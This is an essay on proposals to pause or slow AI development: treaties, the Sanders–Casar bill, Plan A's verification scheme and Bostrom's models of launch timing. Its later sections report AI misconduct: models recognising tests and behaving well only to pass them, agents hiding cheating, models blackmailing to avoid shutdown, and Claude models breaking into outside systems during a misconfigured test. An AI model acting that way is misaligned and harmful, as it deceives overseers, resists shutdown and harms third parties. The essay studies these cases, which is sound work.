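Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty with a similar purpose. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computation used in training, tracked AI chips and restricted dangerous research, while people kept access to today's applications. The researchers have also urged governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous development quickly. A government that isn't ready to stop could still build one, much as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the ability to slow down later.

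### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

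The temporary halt would end when a government department was ready, whether or not anyone had made progress on alignment. It would end too soon if the department quickly wrote weak rules, and it might never end if Congress failed to fund the department, even if alignment proved easy.

The definition of superintelligence creates another difficulty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might apply that wording to models already on sale. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. The OpenAI agents that hid their cheating seem to have the first of these abilities.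 Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, but how much it paused would depend largely on how the department interpreted these terms.

Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors and called for a more measured approach.

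### Plan A's timetable

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of what its authors think governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 under the proposed intervention, Plan A, instead of in 2030 without it.

In one scenario, the United States and China make a deal in the late 2020s to prevent AI from rapidly automating its own improvement. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of these expert-level AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. If they solve it, development continues around 2040. If they don't, the halt can continue indefinitely.

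Plan A stops later than the other two policies so that AI can help with alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in ten years by themselves, but he thinks a billion honest, expert-level AIs working at 100 times human speed plausibly could in a few years. People would first have to make those AIs honest. Until then, safety would depend on keeping them contained, which Plan A treats as possible for AIs at the level of human experts but not for superintelligence.

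Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, also warns against going too slowly. It notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the START arms treaties held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. A deal on AI might also collapse before anyone had used the time well.

### How each side would check the other

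Plan A assumes that both countries will cheat if they can. They would first take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then find existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centres. Plan A estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them. The chips would go to licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other country could install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. This equipment would take one to two years to develop and, Plan A estimates, would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

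Companies would also have to publish their research activity, including their training methods, while keeping customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that this meant "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. He prefers this to monthly auditor visits because rival companies could spot a dangerous experiment that an official might miss, and would have a motive to report it.

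A secret project could still use the missing chips. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that it would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal, and would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo answers people who expect it to be much faster by pointing out that if a small hidden project could build superintelligence in two years, the far larger projects now operating openly could do it in months, which makes the present race even more dangerous. His reply strengthens the case for acting, but it doesn't make the deal easier to enforce.

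If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's newer chips. The chips could need regular codes from the rival government to keep working, or each country could build its data centres abroad, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. One objection is that a country might tolerate cheating because, if it retaliated, it would lose its own chips and badly damage its economy. Kokotajlo wants retaliation to do serious harm to the country that retaliates, so that governments don't use the threat in trade disputes, but a moderately dangerous violation might then go unpunished.

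His greatest concern is instead that regulators could see everything and still approve something dangerous. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

Some readers of *AI 2040* think its Plan A doesn't stop enough AI development. One objected that free publication could spread a far more efficient learning method, after which controls on large data centres would no longer help. They wanted secrecy laws like those for nuclear weapons, with Chinese and American officials inside each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn of the method and could use it in secret. The authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but they conceded in the same discussion, recorded by AI Futures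 Project, that shutting everything down might be better than Plan A.

### What researchers could study during a halt

Many objections to stopping date from 2023. In March of that year, an open letter asked companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but they didn't. When Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing later that year, he couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, because even people who had signed the letter wanted something else.

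Belrose argued that a pause would damage alignment research by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4. She wrote that before 2020, researchers had no general AI to study and their theories contributed little. She cited MIRI's admission that its research had failed. Her account of the field's history shows that experiments help, but we would also expect MIRI to have failed if alignment were very hard.

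Two of Belrose's premises have changed. A halt now would give researchers much more to study than one in 2023, because models can now break into companies and conceal what they are doing. She also thought that developers could already align GPT-4 well and that training would remove secret plots, because such plots don't help a model earn good ratings. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were hiding cheating that could have raised their score. Training that rewards only the score could reinforce such behaviour instead of removing it.

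Her general point still holds, because stronger models may have faults that weaker ones don't. Alexander described a "surgical" pause that would address it by starting just before AI became dangerous. But people might not recognise that moment, which is why supporters of an early halt want to stop sooner.

### The jump when a pause ends

A pause on training doesn't necessarily stop people from making better chips or finding better algorithms. Researchers call the improvements that build up during a pause an overhang. When the pause ends, companies could use them all at once, and AI would advance in a sudden jump instead of small steps that people can test. Belrose thought sudden jumps accounted for almost all the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, so in her view a pause could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

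The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. Belrose used a historical trend in which the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, it grows about 15% in six months, 74% in two years and sixteenfold in ten. Companies could also buy more chips during the pause. Kokotajlo takes this problem seriously and gives the example of a developer that is a year from superintelligence when a deal begins in 2029. If the deal collapses in 2033, the extra computing power might let the developer finish in a month.

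Policies can limit the overhang by covering hardware. A bill announced by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Plan A would let countries keep building but make the new chips easy to destroy. Algorithms are harder to control, because people can keep improving them on small computers and no one can destroy a published idea.

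The objection was also stronger when progress without a pause seemed likely to be gradual, as Belrose expected. AI now does a growing share of AI research, and Kokotajlo's median forecast is that it will do all of it by the end of 2028. If he is right, continuing without a pause could also produce a sudden jump. If automation speeds up research only a little, Belrose's comparison still holds, and a long halt on training that did not cover chips could do more harm than good.

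### When a partial pause is worse than none

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky supported a global pause in principle. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built transformative AI soon. His ideal pause would cover more capable models, the chips for training them and the algorithms that improve them. It would end when people could take another step with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it could resume soon afterwards.

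He was much less sure about the partial pauses that governments might actually adopt. A pause that covered only one country or relied on companies' honesty could shift AI development elsewhere, and a pause that ended without any visible danger could cause a backlash.

Karnofsky thought a moratorium on large training runs would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first and the law ignored chips. He thought it would signal to other countries how serious the danger was. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgement, but together they suggest that durability and public support matter more than closing every loophole. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the durability of a statute, but it doesn't yet have the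 support to pass.

In 2023 Karnofsky preferred to start with company policies that promised a pause under stated conditions, like the if-then commitments he promoted a year later. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. His approach looks weaker now that Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise, but company leaders have become more open to a joint slowdown. Sanders's office quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying in early 2026 that they would support a slowdown if others slowed down too. Whether foreign rivals would slow down is a separate dispute.

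### Enforcement and the risk of a permanent ban

Belrose also opposes an effective worldwide pause because she fears that enforcing it would require a global government powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. She quotes Yudkowsky's advice that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Alexander thought the fear of world dictatorship was misplaced, because treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign them or ignore them. David Manheim, another participant in the debate, cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning as agreements that had worked without tyranny. Neither ban required countries to give up anything as valuable as advanced AI, so the two bans are only modest evidence that an AI ban would hold.

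A ban could also outlast its purpose. Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) contrasts brief moratoria, such as the 1974 halt to some genetic engineering research, with others that may never end. Countries stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1958, and a treaty later turned the halt into a lasting restriction. If an AI ban followed that pattern and alignment was easy, people would lose the benefits of AI for generations.

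How much surveillance a ban requires depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. Plan A can leave laptops and small companies alone because it estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres. The eight-chip limit that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest would cover many universities and small businesses. As chips and algorithms improve, any long ban would have to cover smaller and smaller machines. In 2023 Alexander entered extreme restrictions on computing into an online forecasting model, and its predicted date for transformative AI moved from 2040 to 2070 at the latest.

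## The case for moving fast now and pausing late

A long ban on advanced AI would also delay any medical treatments it brought, and many people alive today would die before they arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped persuade people that misaligned AI could end humanity, now bases an argument for speed on those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to play are safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

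The argument counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. It also leaves out matters that Bostrom calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation. It treats superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI) alike because the distinction doesn't affect the argument.

### Launching now or never

Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that if superintelligence works, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

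The general version has four more symbols. The yearly risk of death is m0 before AGI and m1 after a successful launch, and the quality of a year of life is q0 before and q1 after. Someone with a constant yearly risk m lives 1/m years on average. Never launching is therefore worth q0/m0 in quality-adjusted years, and launching now is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

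If superintelligence added only 20 years, m0 would be 1/40 and m1 would be 1/60. If the quality of life stayed the same, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be two thirds.

A reader in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he meant the model to show only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that people may reasonably object to such unequal outcomes, and may see killing people as different from letting a technology proceed. His reply is fair, but it means a government can conclude very little from the 97% figure alone.

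### How long to wait

Governments and companies can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers the risk of the launch by more than a person's chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have worked. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that a year's wait lowers it by 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, a person has a 2.5% chance of dying that year. The launch would have had an 80% chance of success, so the person's chance of dying and missing a successful launch is also 2%. The reduction in risk and the chance of missing out almost balance, and the best wait is only eight months.

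| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

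The waits are Bostrom's, except that 31.4 corrects a misprint found by a forum commenter. The second column follows from his formula.

The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate speed. When it moves very fast, the risk is soon low and nobody needs to wait long. When it barely moves, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime. The table therefore shows no wait at either end, but for different reasons. With almost no safety progress, launching at a risk of 80% is better than waiting under the model, because the risk will never fall much.

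At a starting risk of 1%, the best choice is to launch immediately unless the risk is falling by about 99% a year. On this view, every year of delay is a pure loss if alignment is easy. But if alignment is hard and research is making progress, even a model that counts only existing people supports waiting for years.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes everyone has a 2.5% risk of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. Using 0.75% in the same rule, someone facing a 20% risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year should wait about 11 years, until the risk reaches about 6%, instead of eight months. The right wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, since today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but eight months is clearly too short.

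These deaths also help estimate the loss from over-response. In the decision table, a pause has a loss of 6 units, on a scale where a catastrophe is 100. If superintelligence would save everyone who dies while waiting for it, the loss from a pause reaches 6 units when 6% of people have died. That takes about two and a half years at Bostrom's death rate and eight at the real one.

### What people want from extra years

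Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their lives, keeping the earlier ones as he adds each new one. The table shows how long it is best to wait after each addition.

| Model | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years count 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
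| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Each extra year adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting the future delays the launch, because most of the promised 1,400 years are far away while the danger is close. If the launch would also improve quality of life, it should come sooner. Discounting can then bring it forward further, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. In the middle column, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality doubles.

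The last row reflects how few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die. Bostrom uses a mild version of this caution, taken from studies of health choices, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. This caution lengthens the waits, but the risks at launch are still very high. In the right-hand column, the launch goes ahead with a 48% chance of killing everyone.

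Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favors an earlier launch. People who are old or very ill can't wait for better odds, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. On an opposing view, a life is "full" at about 70, so the young have far more to lose from a failed launch than the old have to gain from a successful one. Bostrom thinks this view rests on confusing age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

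### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 10.5% in the first 16 months, but only to about 8% over the following five years.

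If AGI were available today, the best pause in this scenario would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, 6.3 years for a risk of 80%, and no pause for a risk of 1%. These results follow almost directly from the scenario's assumptions. The two fast periods last 1.3 years in total, and the five slower years bring the total to 6.3, so the best pause ends when research slows down. Nobody knows how long the fast periods would last, or whether they would happen at all.

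More surprisingly, reaching AGI sooner can be better for people alive today. Suppose AGI is ten years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. Without acceleration, the best plan is to wait the ten years, pause for about four months and launch with a risk of about 8%. If developers could build AGI at once, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 16 months and launch with a risk of about 10.5%. At the model's death rate, someone alive today would have an 87% chance of reaching the long life under the fast plan and 71% under the slow one. At the real death rate, the figures are about 89% and 85%, which reduces the fast plan's advantage from 16 points to 4.

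This result assumes that rushing to AGI doesn't reduce the burst of safety progress that follows, even though researchers would have had far less time to prepare for it. It also assumes that a finished AGI is harmless until someone launches it. The attack on Hugging Face began during testing, which makes the second assumption doubtful. If a system can escape from the laboratory, people remain exposed to it during a late pause. Researchers can also use a model calibrated to real data to test whether late pauses improve safety more than early ones.

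Bostrom considers how the best length of pause would change if people's risk of dying changed while developers waited. If the world's death rate doubled once AGI existed, perhaps because of new weapons, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If anti-ageing medicine arrived without superintelligence and cut deaths to the level of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause for a risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a lower discount rate of 1.5%.

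In Bostrom's most detailed model, developers don't know the risk and have to test for it. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so the tests can tell a terrible system from a tolerable one but can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Developers should then launch after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than set a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly. Both outcomes are better by his measure, provided that whoever is in charge responds to the results.

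### How a pause can go wrong

Nobody can choose the date, although all of these models assume that someone can. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Other critics have raised many of these, including displacement, overhang and a temporary halt that becomes permanent. Others are discussed less often. A pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Campaigners whose warnings go unheeded could lose credibility if no disaster follows. A campaign could also unite AI companies against safety researchers, or convince governments that AI is a prize worth fighting over.

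He also explains how a pause could go on indefinitely without anyone intending it to. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. When those decades have passed, they will be old or dead, and healthy people with the same reasons to wait will have replaced them.

Bostrom looks most favorably on a pause in which the leading developer gives up some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more of the dangers he lists. An international ban could prevent a secret military race if inspectors could verify it, but it is the most likely of the three to become permanent.

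His preferred pause doesn't fit his models very well. He puts the leader's advantage at "a small number of months", while many of the best pauses in the models last more than a year. A late pause of that length would need rivals to cooperate. He suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

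### What economists say about the gamble

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth instead of lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he considers how long people should keep using AI if it makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use.

The answer depends on the value of a year of life. Americans' spending on safety implies that a year is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. An extra year of AI is therefore a good trade, because the 1% risk loses the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption, while growth adds 10%. But as people get richer, they value life more and extra goods less. They should stop AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, which is the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk.

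How soon that happens depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all, whichever of these values is right. Even unlimited wealth changes little when γ is 2 or more, because consumption can add only a limited amount to a person's wellbeing. At γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7 on Jones's scale, which could justify at most a one-in-seven chance of death.

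The acceptable risk rises if AI also saves lives. In slides on this work, Jones (2025) reports that even someone with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates. Such a person gains little from extra consumption but a lot from extra years of life, and does not care whether cancer or AI kills them. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree more than one would think from their headline numbers. A cautious person should accept a risk of a few percent at most if AI mainly makes people richer, but might accept a risk ten times as high if it greatly extends their life.

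Houlden (2024) extends the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* so that a pause can make AI safer. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

A person-affecting view also supports spending far more on safety, as Jones (2025) shows in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. The money might achieve little, so Jones runs many simulations that vary how well it works. In most of them, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of GDP every year, and the average is over 8%. These figures give no weight to future generations. Bostrom's moral starting point therefore doesn't justify neglecting safety research, which in his models determines how long people have to wait.

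### Whether to count only people now alive

Critics object most to the decision to leave out future generations. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the commenter habryka compared it to the outlook of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying. He added that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have staked humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality.

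The best date depends heavily on this choice. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would ignore the ordinary death rate and weigh AI against other threats to humanity, as Alexander did and as McAleese (2022) does in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* If, for illustration, those other threats add up to 0.1% a year, and AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months. Even so, Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would accept more risk.

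Giving up a little self-interest is enough to change the answer. One forum commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic model for people willing to sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the eight-month case, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live about another 1,000. Every launch in Bostrom's table comes at least four years later in this version.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He would give it some seats in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics lets several theories bargain, and he thinks working out what each theory implies is useful. He also argued that governments behave more like people who care about their living citizens than like people who weigh all possible generations equally. Another commenter supported him, citing falling birth rates and a survey in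 which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka answered that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that any politician would be horrified to learn that humanity had become infertile, even if everyone alive would be happy. Both sides have a point. Most people seem to care somewhat about the future, and in the rebuilt model that is enough to add years to the wait.

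### Consent, distribution and the promised cures

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that a launch would risk everyone's life and that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, which a surgeon needs before operating. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks that requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's people. He doubts they would get it, because he thinks most people would find it absurd to risk an AI apocalypse for a thousand-year life. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly said on the forum that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as for the world not to end.

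Bostrom told Kulveit that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects that whatever process decides won't be fully legitimate. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question about what would make a launch permissible.

The paper discusses distribution mainly by comparing the dates that the old and the young, or the rich and the poor, would prefer. It assumes everyone gets the longer life. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. If one person in ten got the treatment, the acceptable risk in the first model would fall from 97% to 77%, but the other nine would risk their lives and gain nothing. Another commenter feared an outcome worse than death, in which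 powerful people use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. The models can't represent this because they count every failure as a quick death.

The medical gains are an assumption too. Bostrom admitted on the forum that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. His later models depend less on the number because they discount the distant future. He also assumes that death rates drop as soon as a launch succeeds, although he expects medicines from near-AGI systems to spend years in clinical trials. The acceptable risk depends much more on whether there are any cures than on when they arrive. In the first model, a 20-year delay would lower it only from 97% to about 95%.

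Critics also complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely doctors are to extend life without superintelligence, although he says that longer lives could push the best date back considerably. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer, but pointed out that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

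### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

For readers who want a practical summary, Bostrom offers the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely, when a short pause could do the most good. He cautions that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The paper doesn't recommend launching superintelligence today or name a level of risk that governments should accept.

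That advice is a reason against an early halt like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, but pausing late still requires building the ability to stop. The advice also depends on counting only existing people and on large medical gains.

Bostrom's wording is sometimes less careful than his conclusion. In the working paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the forum version he writes that this "becomes plausible". Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste without having to defend it. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the slogan as a general case for acceleration and leave out the assumptions. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same had happened to much of his other work.

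## Whether the difficulty of alignment can be learned in time

Bostrom's late pause and a policy that tightens in stages both depend on someone finding out how hard alignment is before developers take an irreversible step. If researchers can tell in time whether alignment is hard, a government loses little by starting with light rules. Otherwise, a government that waits for evidence is in practice letting development continue.

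### Passing a test for the wrong reason

An aligned model and a model that behaves well only to pass tests will act the same on any test they both recognise. Anthropic met a mild version of this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

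Better-disguised tests would help, but testers can't safely create situations in which a model could go rogue and succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these situations "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). Testers therefore have to assume that a model that behaves well when rebellion would fail will also behave well when it would succeed. That assumption may be true, but ordinary tests can't check it.

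The examples used in alignment training don't fully determine a model's values either. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had read beforehand. This is encouraging for developers, who gain a way to steer the result, but someone who saw only the shared training examples could not have predicted which values each model would adopt.

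### A clean audit and a caught lie

As an earlier example showed, a passed test may barely lower the chance of the hard world, but a caught lie can raise it a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official gives the hard world a 20% chance. A clean audit is 95% likely if the world is easy or intermediate, and 70% likely if it is hard. After one, her estimate for the hard world is

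(0.2 × 0.70) / (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.14/0.90, or about 16%.

Suppose instead the auditors catch the model concealing what it has done, which is 20% likely if alignment is hard and 2% likely otherwise. Her estimate of the probability that alignment is hard becomes 0.04/0.056, or about 71%.

The two results differ so much because a clean audit is only about 1.4 times as likely outside the hard world as in it, while finding concealment is ten times as likely in the hard world. One clean audit leaves her estimate of the chance of a hard world above 13%, the threshold for preferring a pause to regulation. Two would lower it to 12%, but only if they were independent. A second audit adds nothing if it would miss whatever the first one missed, and auditors who use the same methods on the same family of models have the same blind spots.

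Finding concealment would be strong evidence that alignment is hard, but in this example, each audit has only a 20% chance of finding it when alignment is hard. The staged policy described earlier needed slightly more than an 80% chance that clear evidence would appear in time, which would take eight independent audits. If models became dangerous after three audits, the chance would be only 49%.

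The 71% also depends heavily on assuming that concealment is rare outside the hard world. Martin's difficulty scale predicts concealment from level 4 upwards, which is still in the intermediate world. Suppose the official splits her remaining 80% into 50% for easy and 30% for intermediate, and expects auditors to find concealment 1% of the time in the easy world and 15% of the time in the intermediate one. Catching a lie then raises the probability of the hard world to 44% and of the intermediate world to 50%, and lowers that of the easy world to 6%. The decision table would still favour a pause, but she has mainly learned that alignment isn't easy. The OpenAI agents that tried to hide their cheating in July 2026 are likewise strong evidence against the easy world, but they help much less in distinguishing the other two.

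### Training that carries over to new situations

The best evidence for optimism comes from attempts to make good behaviour spread beyond the cases a model trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a fault in older Claude models, which, in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged a rival system's research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it still misbehaved. They counted the training material in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

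| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained refusals | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. The AI never faced a dilemma itself in that material, yet the model improved as much as it had with 28 times as much training on cases resembling the test. It also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Constitutional documents also improved models in a way that lasted through later reinforcement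 learning.

Kutasov and colleagues also explain why training on the test itself is a bad idea. It can make the test less useful as a measurement without fixing the model's behavior. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew on the broader methods.

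These results are more likely if alignment is easy or intermediate than if it is hard, but how much more is debatable. The experiments used models much weaker than today's, and they measured behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (earn a high score by cheating) when its training rewards that. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports their caution, finding that training on synthetic documents doesn't protect a model from the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who had studied the original blackmail problem, describes four more failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Seven months after his colleagues at Anthropic showed that alignment training sometimes generalises very well, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability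 team priorities update* (2026) that it "often generalizes poorly".

Both can be right, because developers can't yet predict which training will carry over. A reliable way to predict this would greatly help a government that is waiting for evidence. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict misalignment from training data, which could give a warning before anyone uses the finished model.

### The break-ins by Claude models

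Evidence from real systems arrived by accident. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

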